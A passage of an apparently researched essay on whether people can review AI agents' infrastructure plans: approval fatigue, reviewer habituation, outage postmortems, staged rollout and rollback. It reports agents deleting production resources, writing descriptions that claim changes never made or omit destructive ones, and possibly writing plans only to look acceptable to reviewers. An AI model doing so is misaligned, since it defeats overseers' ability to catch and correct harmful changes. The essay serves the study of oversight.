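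The deterrent effect of review depends much more on the author being human. An engineer who has to defend a change to colleagues risks embarrassment and remembers the last time a board sent one back. An agent has no reputation to protect and may have no record of the previous review. Its operators can tell it that a reviewer will check the plan, but this may only lead it to write plans that look acceptable. The instruction in *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* to prefer a clean plan over a complete one had this weakness. If boards work mainly by making authors more careful, they will work less well for agents, and a low rejection rate will be more worrying.

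Peer review is also weaker when an agent writes the change. The 2014 survey described teams that held themselves accountable for their code. In such a team, the author can usually explain why a setting has a certain value, and both the author and the reviewer may have to repair the system if it breaks. An agent's explanation may be no more reliable than the one at PocketOS. The reviewer may then be the first person to think about the change, which is harder than checking a colleague's reasoning.

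Separation of duties becomes ambiguous when an engineer tells an agent what to do and then approves the result. Only one person is involved, and that person wants the change to go through, but the log shows an author and an approver, so a simple audit would pass. By the standard in *Accelerate*, the reviewer must not have taken part in writing the change, and someone who wrote the instructions arguably did. The records may not even show that an agent was involved, as Barrak and colleagues found with pull requests. To keep the protection auditors intend, an organisation would have to record who instructed the agent and require approval from a second person. Each change would then need two people's time, however quickly the agent wrote it.

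## Can people review plans as fast as agents produce them?

Requiring a second person to approve every change by an agent works only if that person has time to read the plans. Suppose a company's agents produce 200 plans a day, and one engineer reviews them all. At three minutes each, this takes ten hours. In an eight-hour day without breaks or other work, she can review 160, so the backlog grows by 40 plans a day. After five days, a new plan has 200 others ahead of it and waits more than a working day, which is long enough for many plans to go stale.

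Most of her objections would also be wrong. Assume that 1% of the plans are harmful, and that she flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. The two harmful plans a day produce about two correct flags (1.8 on average), and the 198 harmless plans produce about ten false ones. The share of her flags that are right is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%,

or roughly one in six. She makes few mistakes per plan, but there are 99 harmless plans for every harmful one. If each flag takes another 15 minutes to investigate, that adds almost three hours to her day. Someone whose suspicions keep turning out to be unfounded is also likely to become less suspicious.

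These numbers are assumptions, and the 90% is probably generous.

### How often people accept what an agent asks

Claude Code, the agent that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform, can ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many similar requests.

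As with change boards, a high approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic counted how many prompts users accepted, but not how long users looked at each one or how many of the accepted commands did damage. The figure also leaves out commands that no longer trigger a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that allow some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

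Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

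The testers weren't working on their own systems, and an engineer protecting her company's database might check more carefully. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic had an interest in a low number, because the post announces an automated check that replaces most prompts. The drop from 17% to 5% also compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Part of the drop may come from fast clickers, who reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Still, these objections are unlikely to explain the whole gap between a catch rate of 13.6% and one of 90%. At 13.6%, the engineer with 200 plans a day would stop one or two of the ten harmful plans that arrive in a working week.

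The testers judged a command rather than a plan. No published experiment seems to have given people infrastructure plans with planted faults and counted how many they found, so nobody knows the catch rate for plans. It may well be higher than the rate for commands. Users reject 39% of the written proposals that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which it also calls plans. Many of those users probably see no danger in the proposal and prefer a different approach, but they have evidently read it.

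Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. The survey asked about seven types of action, including changes to infrastructure, databases and production configuration, and 21% to 36% of developers often approved each type without close review.

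Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. However, the difference between developers who had and hadn't heard of a problem remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for experience and frequency of use.

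Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line lists of code changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production configuration without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A plan could do the same for infrastructure changes.

### Do reviewers become less careful with experience?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories declined over the same months,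 so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

The typical time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests spent most of this time in a queue, and that reviewers were approving by habit as their workload grew. Another explanation is that the agents improved. Better code would earn more approvals and fewer comments, so the fall in comments is consistent with both explanations. Approval was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but the study didn't measure code quality directly.

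Pull requests made with AI merge less often than human-written ones, though an unmerged pull request hasn't necessarily failed a review. LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human-written ones (Lines, *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*). The gap is much smaller for infrastructure code. Barrak and colleagues found that, within the same repositories, pull requests openly submitted by agents merged 10.4 percentage points less often than human ones, and those submitted through a developer's or conventional bot's account merged 4.0 points less often. Most of the agents' unmerged pull requests were closed without a stated reason, and maintainers explicitly rejected only a few per cent of them.

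Experienced users may also supervise differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. This can work well for code on a laptop, but with live infrastructure an interruption may come too late, as when Grigorev stopped the first apply after it had created duplicates.

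### Larger changes, and more of them

Agents' changes tend to be larger than people's. Barrak and colleagues found that the median pull request for infrastructure code changed 71 lines when a human wrote it, 247 when an agent submitted it openly, and 302 when an agent's work was submitted through another account. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), which uses data from the company's customers, reports that the average pull request grew by 71.8% with heavier use of AI.

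In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers said that large changes were difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. About half said they had trouble spotting problems in code that looks plausible. These answers fit the common advice to keep changes small, but they measure how hard review feels, not how many faults reviewers miss. None of these studies timed reviewers, so they can't show how much the catch rate falls when a reviewer spends one minute on a plan instead of three.

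Most figures on how much work agents do come from companies that sell products for that work. Vercel, which hosts web applications, announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. Vercel handles about six million deployments a day, but paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* that this total includes previews, which agents create in large numbers and which never reach customers. The agents' share therefore measures how often they start deployments on Vercel, not how much production infrastructure they change. Vercel also markets the lack of a human step as an advantage, arguing that handling Terraform state manually "breaks" the agent's autonomous loop.

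Estimates of the share of changes that come from agents depend heavily on what counts as an agent's change. Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* reports that agents detectably generated 27.6% of pull requests in April 2026, up from less than 1% in February 2025. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) puts the share at under 1% in data up to March 2026, because it counts only pull requests that an agent wrote and submitted without a person starting the work. Both figures can be right, but the broader count matters more for the reviewer's workload, since she has to read the change whoever started it.

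Some changes are merged without any review. Faros found that the number of these merges rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high use of AI, and by 76.3% in its later data. Both are relative increases, and Faros doesn't publish the starting level, so the figures don't show what share of all changes goes unreviewed.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 44.3% of a small sample of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer. Amplifying didn't count pull request authors as reviewers, so a developer who read the agent's work closely and then merged it under their own name would not count. Unreviewed changes are also common without agents. A press release, *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%*, reports that 90% of major changes on GitHub merged without any approval or comment, but many projects there have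 only one developer.

The only figure specific to infrastructure comes from a survey by Spacelift, which sells a system for controlling Terraform runs. Spacelift's *Guardrails for AI-Generated Infrastructure* reports that 76% of infrastructure teams would apply AI-written Terraform code to production with minimal or no review, and that a third of those would skip review entirely. These figures describe what teams would do, and "minimal" could mean a quick but sensible look at a simple plan. Only 20% of the organisations tracked the error rate of AI-written changes, so most cannot tell whether their reviews catch anything.

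### When the agent describes its own plan

A reviewer with 200 plans to read will probably start with the description, which the agent has usually written too. For the change that would replace the online shop's database, the agent might write, "Turns on storage encryption for the shop database to resolve the security finding." This is true but doesn't mention that the existing database would be deleted. The agent may have left that out without meaning to hide it, because it didn't realise that the setting forces a replacement. It can't warn the reviewer about an effect it doesn't know about, so its description is least useful where it has misunderstood the change.

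*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with actual changes in 23,247 pull requests by agents and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. At 1.7%, three or four of the 200 plans a day would have a misleading description. The true rate may be higher, because the scoring method missed almost half of the mismatches that human annotators found in a test sample. The method also relied on rough signs, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed, and would not detect that a one-word edit deletes a database.

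The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inconsistent. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed a change it hadn't made, which a reviewer can often spot easily, for instance because the pull request is empty. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, which is much more dangerous for infrastructure. Reviewers still accepted 115 of the 406 pull requests with serious mismatches. That rate (28.3%) is far below the 80.0% for other pull requests, so many reviewers either were not fooled or rejected the work for some other reason.

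Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes such descriptions riskier. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people tend to accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions, and that an early error can then spread. For example, if an agent links a change to the wrong task, later summaries will explain the change in terms of that task, and the system may assign a reviewer who knows the wrong part of the software. This warning is an argument about a proposed system, not an experimental result.

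Some experimental evidence suggests that AI-written text steers what reviewers look at. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers shifted their attention to the points in those reviews. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. A description by the agent that made the change could well be worse than these critiques, since it gives the reviewer reasons to approve.

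Anthropic came to a similar view about its own automated check. The model that decides whether to block a command receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the check became worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. When Anthropic gave it only the agent's commands, it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. People may respond differently, but it makes sense for a human reviewer, too, to see the original request and the plan first, and to read the agent's explanation only after forming a view. Grigorev would then have seen the list of deletions before the agent's remark that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner.

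### Would smaller plans help?

Smaller plans help most when one plan is too large to understand. Splitting a plan with a hundred actions by system, for example, would let each reviewer check a part they know. But many infrastructure changes are already small, like the one-word edit that deletes the shop's database. *TerraProbe* cites a study of 360 bugs in infrastructure code in which the average fix changed eight lines.

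Splitting plans doesn't reduce the total workload either. Suppose the engineer spends one of her three minutes per plan finding out what the change is for and the other two reading it. If the agents split every plan in half, she gets 400 plans that take two minutes each, or 13 hours and 20 minutes instead of ten hours. If she still flags 5% of harmless plans, her false flags double to about 20 a day. Her error rate would probably fall with simpler plans, but it would have to halve to keep the number of false flags the same. Splitting can also separate changes that are dangerous only in combination. For example, a plan that turns off a database's deletion protection and another that replaces the database may each look reasonable.

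### Reviewing only the risky plans

The alternative is to let most plans through without a person and spend the time on the rest. Assume that a sorting rule picks out 40 of the 200 plans, and that these contain 80% of the harmful ones. The engineer can then read all 40 at three minutes each in two hours. The results for a five-day week with ten harmful plans would be:

| Method | Hours of review per week | Harmful plans stopped | Harmful plans applied |
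|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 1,000 plans, catches 90% | 50 | 9 | 1 |
| Approves all 1,000 with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% | Unknown | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Reads the 200 riskiest, catches 90% | 10 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Targeted review lets through almost three times as many harmful plans as careful review of everything, which takes 50 hours a week, but it is far better than clicking through plans while tired. With these numbers, even carefully reading a random fifth of the plans would stop 18% of the harmful ones, more than the testers' 13.6%. Targeted review would also lead the engineer to make fewer false flags, and about 43% of the flags in the selected group would be right, instead of 15%.

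All this depends on how plans are sorted, and sorting them by type of change doesn't work very well. Barrak and colleagues suggest delegating modifications of existing resources to agents and reviewing removals, migrations and extensions more closely. About a quarter of agents' removals and migrations could destroy resources that hold data, and a similar share of extensions broadened someone's permissions. But 10.4% of modifications also broadened permissions, and 7.5% could destroy data. Encrypting the shop's database would count as a modification and skip review. The researchers chose their thresholds after seeing the results, and their labels for destructive changes, assigned by a language model, are tentative. A rule that looks for deletions and replacements in the plan itself would do better in this case, because it would flag the database change whatever the agent called it. That alone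 doesn't show that software can sort plans reliably enough.

Spacelift recommends a simple version, in which designated people must approve any change to access permissions, networks or the storage of the state file. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes another way to ask for approval less often, by letting the agent work freely within fixed boundaries. For the shop, the boundary could be a test account with no access to production. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even when its automated check is on.

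The survey answers about production configuration and safety-critical systems suggest that calling a plan risky doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it closely. The main benefit of flagging risky plans is that the reviewer sees 40 plans a day and has a realistic amount of time for each.

### Summaries computed from the plan

Instead of asking the agent to describe its plan, a team can have an ordinary program extract the most important facts from Terraform's machine-readable plan. For the shop's database, the output could look like this:

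```
DELETED AND RE-CREATED: 1
  aws_db_instance.shop   (database, holds data)
  cause: storage_encrypted  false -> true

OTHER CHANGES: none
```

The program includes the deletion regardless of what the agent intended or says about it. But someone has to specify which kinds of resource hold data and make sure the agent can't change that list.

In an experiment in *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), eighteen graduate students in software engineering judged whether updates to an agent had preserved certain behaviours. When they saw automated test results alongside the diff, they wrongly accepted fewer updates and wrongly rejected fewer, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The study concerned agent behaviour, not cloud infrastructure, and the tests were part of the system that the paper proposes. The result is still relevant to plan review, because a reviewer who sees ten false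 flags a day needs to make fewer errors of both kinds.

A computed summary omits whatever the plan omits, such as the backups that AWS will delete along with the shop's database. If summaries cut the reading time per plan from three minutes to one, the engineer could get through 200 plans in three hours and 20 minutes. But she would see 200 similar summaries a day and might stop reading them too.

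An organisation can check whether this is happening by using the method from Anthropic's experiment. The pipeline would occasionally show the reviewer a plan with a planted deletion, then discard the plan whether or not she approved it. One such plan each working day would take her three minutes. After four weeks, the organisation would have 20 answers, enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches nine out of ten harmful plans from one who catches one or two out of ten.

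## Would a previewed plan have prevented the large configuration outages?

Even a careful reviewer can catch only the faults that appear in the plan. Postmortems, the reports that companies publish to explain outages, give some idea of which serious faults would appear there. The questions to ask about each outage are what a preview would have shown, whether a competent reviewer could have spotted the fault, and what limited the damage or could have limited it.

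The previews are hypothetical, since none of the postmortems mentions a Terraform plan. None lists an AI agent as the cause either. This section assumes that a preview would have accurately listed every setting and record about to change, and that the reviewer knew the system well but did not know an outage was coming. The last assumption is hard to apply fairly, because a fault tends to look obvious to anyone who has read the postmortem.

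### Changes that would have looked harmless

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019. Its network relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One module, Bot Management, estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. It reads a file of "features", the traits that its machine-learning model takes into account. Cloudflare (2025) explains how a database change broke the module:

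1. Engineers gave database users explicit permission to see the details of a second set of tables, which the users could already reach indirectly.
2. The query that generated the feature file asked for the columns of a certain table but didn't specify which database to look in. It now found the table twice and returned duplicate features.
3. The software that handled traffic accepted at most 200 features, because it reserved memory for them in advance. The new file had more than 200, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

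Many websites that use Cloudflare returned error pages for about three hours. A preview of the database change would have shown a new read permission, which the engineers were granting for good security reasons. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that the query did not change, so it wouldn't have appeared in the preview. To foresee the outage, a reviewer would have had to know that a query for an unrelated product worked only because the permission was missing.

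Even a reviewer who foresaw the duplicates might not have foreseen the outage. Cloudflare normally used about 60 features, so the reviewer would have expected about 120, well under the limit of 200. Cloudflare writes that the rows "more than" doubled but doesn't explain how the file exceeded the limit.

A preview of the feature file would have been more useful, because it would have shown the duplicates. But Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes, which is too often for a person to review each one. A program could have rejected any file with too many features.

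Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025. Engineers were gradually rolling out a change that made the firewall examine more of each request, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger amount, so the engineers turned it off with a second change, which reached every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), this switched off a type of rule that nobody had switched off before, which triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in the older version of its traffic software. Customers who account for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic were affected for about 25 minutes.

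The preview would have shown one internal tool being turned off, with no effect on customers. The engineers followed a standard procedure that had worked several times. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) presumes that they saw the change as routine, and argues that nobody can treat every change the same, even though any change can cause an outage. If Cloudflare had sent only its riskiest plans to a reviewer, it probably would not have included this one.

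Microsoft's outage of 29 October 2025 would have been even harder to foresee. Azure Front Door receives visitors' requests for websites and applications at more than 200 locations. Microsoft's software translates each customer's settings into metadata that the servers there can read. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a particular sequence of customer changes, processed by two versions of the translating software, produced metadata that crashed the servers. They loaded it normally and failed later, while clearing out old configuration in the background. Every application on the platform had connection problems.

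A preview would have listed ordinary customer settings, each presumably valid. It would not have shown the order of the changes or which version of the software had processed them, and the fault depended on both.

It is less clear whether a previewed plan would have prevented the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Google's incident report, which traces the outage to a feature that Google added on 29 May to Service Control, a system that checks requests against policies and quotas. The feature contained faulty code, but that code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. Two weeks later, a policy record with unintended blank fields was inserted, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields in every region and crashed repeatedly.

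In principle, a preview of the policy record would have included the blank fields, and someone who knew what the policy was for might have noticed that values were missing. But many settings are blank for good reasons, and a preview can make them easy to overlook. For example, Terraform's printed plan for a new resource leaves out settings that have no value. A reviewer who did notice would have expected one policy to fail rather than a worldwide crash, and might have let it through to be fixed later.

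The largest outage of 2026 also began with a change that had seemed safe. On 12 November, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world for more than 24 hours (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). According to Microsoft's final report (2026), a hidden defect in Windows made network servers stop responding when three conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the servers that also handled email, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal. The defect came from a software change that Microsoft had begun releasing in July (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*) and that had run worldwide for more than three months. A preview would have shown a new software version in July and a routine move of Teams traffic in November.

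### Changes aimed at the wrong things

In April 2022 Atlassian, which makes the project-management software Jira, deleted 883 customer sites when it meant to delete only an outdated app from them. The team that requested the deletion supplied the sites' IDs instead of the app's IDs, and Atlassian's deletion interface accepted either kind without a warning. Colleagues had reviewed the deletion script, according to Atlassian (2022), but they checked only which interface it called and how, not whether the IDs referred to apps or to sites.

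A preview that printed only the IDs would have been as uninformative as the script. One that looked up each ID would have made the mistake obvious, as in this invented example:

```
DELETE  site  example-customer.atlassian.net
        contains: Jira, Confluence, 412 users
```

A reviewer expecting the word "app" would have seen "site" 883 times. This is the clearest case in which a preview would have prevented an outage, because the lookup would have shown the mismatch. Terraform plans usually include each resource's type, which would have helped here.

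A Cloudflare outage on 20 February 2026 had a similar cause. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. Engineers wrote a clean-up task to remove prefixes that customers no longer wanted. The task was supposed to request only prefixes marked for deletion, but it left the value of the deletion filter empty. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the server treated the empty value as a request for all prefixes, and the task began deleting everything it received. It removed about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes (25%) from Cloudflare's network before an engineer stopped it.

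The code review missed the fault. It concentrated on the steps a customer would take, not on a task that runs by itself. A preview of the first run would have listed 4,306 deletions where an engineer expected a small number, and the total alone would have revealed the fault. However, the task was meant to run regularly and unattended, so Cloudflare would have needed either someone to preview at least the first run or an automatic limit on deletions.

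It is less clear whether a preview would have prevented Microsoft's outage of 2 February 2026. An automatic task was supposed to turn off anonymous access to Microsoft's own storage accounts, except where a service needed it. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), faulty data caused the task to include accounts that were open on purpose, which held software packages that Azure's virtual machines download when they start. Customers couldn't reliably create or expand groups of virtual machines for more than six hours, and jobs on GitHub's build service timed out. A preview would have listed the accounts, and someone who recognised the package stores could have objected. But each line would have looked like a sensible security improvement. Microsoft doesn't say how many accounts there were, but in a list of thousands, a reviewer could easily have missed a few that didn't belong.

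The same page describes an earlier case, from December 2025, in which an internal Microsoft system automatically replaced the keys that Azure's management service used to read its access rules. Customers in Azure's separate clouds for China and the US government had trouble managing their resources. The service needed someone to coordinate each key change by hand, but automatic replacement had been left on by mistake. A preview would have shown that it was on, and someone who knew the service could have objected. But the harm came only when a timer ran out, months after Microsoft created the keys, and nobody has to approve anything at that point. A preview is therefore most useful when someone turns on the timer.

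### Checks that failed or that people bypassed

Three weeks before its worldwide crash, Azure Front Door had a smaller outage. On 7 October 2025 a customer's change triggered a defect that produced bad metadata, and Azure's automatic protection system stopped the metadata from spreading. Two days later, according to Tiwari and colleagues, engineers cleaned up the metadata by hand in a way that bypassed the protection system. The metadata then spread to more servers and crashed some of them, which affected about 6% of the service's availability in Europe and 16% in Africa.

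A preview of the clean-up would probably have shown it releasing or rewriting a few internal records. The records wouldn't have looked dangerous, but a reviewer could have asked why the protection system had blocked them. The block was a better warning than anything a list of changes could have contained, but an engineer might understandably have treated a stuck record as a nuisance to clear.

A check also failed to prevent Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that connects Facebook's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command disconnected the whole backbone. A tool that audits such commands should have stopped it, but the tool had a bug.

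Any reviewer would have rejected an accurate preview that showed every data centre losing its connection. But people rarely ask for a preview of a command that is meant only to measure something. Facebook would also have needed software to predict the command's effect, and its audit tool, which had a similar purpose, was wrong. In Communications of the ACM, the security expert Johnny Young found it alarming that the audit tool could be a single point of failure. A preview can also become a single point of failure if the only protection is a person who relies on it.

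### How the ten outages compare

| Outage | What a preview would have shown | Could a reviewer have seen the fault? | What limited the damage, or would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Probably nothing, because the command was meant only to measure capacity | Yes, if the preview had predicted the effect correctly | A second, independent check, and a way in that didn't depend on the backbone |
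| Atlassian, April 2022 | A list of IDs to delete | Yes, if the preview had said what each ID was | Deletions that can be undone |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy record with blank fields | Possibly the blanks, but not the crash | A switch to turn on the new code gradually |
| Azure Front Door, 9 October 2025 | A clean-up of stuck records | Possibly, by asking why they were stuck | A protection system that nobody can bypass |
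| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Ordinary customer settings | No | Loading the metadata fully before it spreads |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A new read permission | Very unlikely | Rejecting the oversized file and keeping the old one |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | An internal tool being turned off | No | A quick rollback did, and a staged rollout would have |
| Azure storage, 2 February 2026 | Anonymous access ending on a list of accounts | Possibly, if the list was short | A slower rollout with a working health check |
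| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | 4,306 deletions | Yes, from the number alone | Gradual deletion did, and an automatic limit would have |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Traffic moving between servers | No | A faster way to restart the servers with the old code |

A previewed plan would very likely have prevented the Atlassian outage and Cloudflare's February outage, if someone competent had read it. It would probably not have prevented four of the others, including both of Cloudflare's worldwide outages in 2025. Whether it would have prevented the remaining four depends on details that the companies haven't published, or on how alert the reviewer was.

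The preview would have helped most where the change applied to the wrong things or to too many of them, and least where the change was what the engineers intended but other software reacted badly to it. In the latter cases, the faults were in programs that the change didn't touch, sometimes in code written years earlier. Cloudflare says that coding rules it wrote later would have led reviewers to reject both of its 2025 faults before the code reached production. Reviewing the programs might therefore have prevented outages that reviewing the change could not, although such rules are easier to write after an outage.

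This is moderately encouraging for the oversight of agents. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agents acted on the wrong resources, and an informative preview can reveal that kind of mistake. But an agent can also make a correct, well-described change that triggers a hidden fault, and a reviewer is unlikely to prevent that.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a change reaches a small part of the system first and spreads further only while health measurements such as error rates stay good. Azure Front Door, for example, sends customers' settings to test locations, then to a few real ones, and then to increasingly large groups. After each stage, it checks the servers that already have the change and stops the rollout if too many requests fail or take too long.

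A staged rollout limits the damage even when nobody understands the fault. The harm is roughly the share of traffic affected multiplied by the time until engineers undo the change. On 5 December Cloudflare lost 28% of its traffic for 25 minutes, equivalent to losing all of it for about seven minutes. If the change had gone to one server in a hundred first, and engineers had still taken 25 minutes to undo it, the equivalent would have been about four seconds. Staging helps meet the last of the four conditions for meaningful review, because someone can notice the problem while it is still small.

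Google rolled out its new code in stages, region by region, but the faulty part didn't run until the code later read the policy record, which Google hadn't rolled out in stages. Google says that a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for selected projects first, would have exposed the fault in testing, according to a copy of its report published by the ticketing company Ventrata.

Cloudflare had the same gap on 18 November. Engineers were updating the database a part at a time, but every file it generated went to the whole network. The staged change made the outage harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept recovering and failing as good and bad files alternated. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to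 go down at the same time.

A staged rollout works only if a fault appears before the next stage begins. On 29 October Azure's servers passed every health check and crashed only after the metadata had spread worldwide. Microsoft had another such failure in December 2025, in the service that grants temporary administrator rights. A configuration change passed through several stages without errors and reached a busier group of servers late on a Friday. Customers began to have problems on Monday morning, about 58 hours later, when the servers ran out of database connections. After that delay, engineers didn't connect the problem with the change. They reversed the change anyway, more than eight hours after the first errors, and the service recovered.

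Early stages can also miss a fault because they differ from later ones. Atlassian's script first ran on 30 sites and correctly deleted only the app. Someone had collected the IDs for that run before the misunderstanding, so it didn't test the bad input used in the main run. Before the Microsoft 365 outage, Microsoft had tested the software in its laboratories on less powerful machines than the newer ones where the defect was worst.

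The health check may itself be wrong. The storage change of 2 February 2026 was supposed to roll out region by region, but a defect in the health assessment let it spread quickly to many regions. Another entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an update to network gateways in September 2026. Each customer had at least two gateways so that one could keep working while another restarted. The system marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had reloaded their settings, then restarted the others. Some customers lost their connection because none of their gateways was ready.

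Terraform has no built-in staged rollout. It applies a plan without checking along the way whether customers can still use the system. A team can get a similar result by splitting a change into several plans and watching the service between applies. The online shop could change one web server, check for an hour that customers can still pay, and then change the other. The shop has only one database, so it can't stage a database change this way. The closest substitute is to make the change on a restored copy first.

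### What the delay costs

Azure Front Door used to deliver customers' settings worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes, which Tiwari and colleagues describe as the industry norm. After the October outages, Microsoft added delivery stages and lengthened the waits between them, which raised the time to about 45 minutes. A customer trying to block an attacker therefore waits over half an hour longer. If a customer breaks their own website with a wrong setting, the mistake may take 45 minutes to spread and the correction another 45.

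The delay people accept depends on the kind of change. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to release new versions of the Front Door software and more than 12 hours to distribute updated lists of attack patterns. Customers would hardly accept either delay for changes to their own settings. Microsoft also blocked all customer changes from 29 October to 5 November while it added safeguards.

Cloudflare had preferred speed for a similar reason, since attackers change their methods quickly. Its internal distribution system could bring a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds. After the two outages, it concluded that such speed is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually and are reversed automatically if the measurements get worse. In some systems, changes reach customers on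 the free plan first, so those customers bear most of the risk.

A gradual release can also create new faults, because old and new versions run side by side while it is under way, and more changes overlap. The bad metadata of 29 October came from customer changes handled by two software versions. Engineers who release gradually therefore have to test combinations of versions as well as each version by itself. Microsoft has since extended its tests in this direction.

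### Fast rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. It kept Cloudflare's outage on 5 December short. Automatic alerts went off about three minutes after the change, engineers reversed it 21 minutes later, and the reversal reached the whole network within a minute. The engineers knew which change to suspect, and the old setting still worked.

Azure's rollback system can automatically return to the "last known good" configuration, which it saves whenever a rollout finishes successfully. On 29 October, the bad metadata had passed every check, so the system saved it as good before the servers crashed. Restarting also took about four and a half hours because each server had to reload hundreds of thousands of customer configurations. Microsoft later cut this to about an hour by keeping a copy on each server, and aimed for less than ten minutes.

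In September 2026, falling back to saved settings worked. The Azure gateways that had lost their settings tried for about 30 minutes to download them again, then loaded their own saved copies and reconnected. The copies were good because the fault was in the service that delivered the settings, not in the settings. A saved version is a safe fallback only if it has run for longer than faults usually take to appear. Keeping several older versions also helps, and Microsoft has made it easier to return to any of them.

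In the Microsoft 365 outage, the change was so old that Microsoft's normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse it. Engineers had to write an update that restored the old code, then take servers out of service in groups to install it and restart them. Simply restarting the servers didn't work, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back.

A successful rollback can cause a similar surge. When Microsoft restored access to the storage accounts after the outage of 2 February, all the delayed jobs resumed at once. They overloaded a service that virtual machines and other resources use to identify themselves, first in one US region and then in a second that took over its traffic. Recovery took about six more hours. Facebook had practised for such a surge in its "storm" drills, which take whole data centres offline. It brought its services back gradually.

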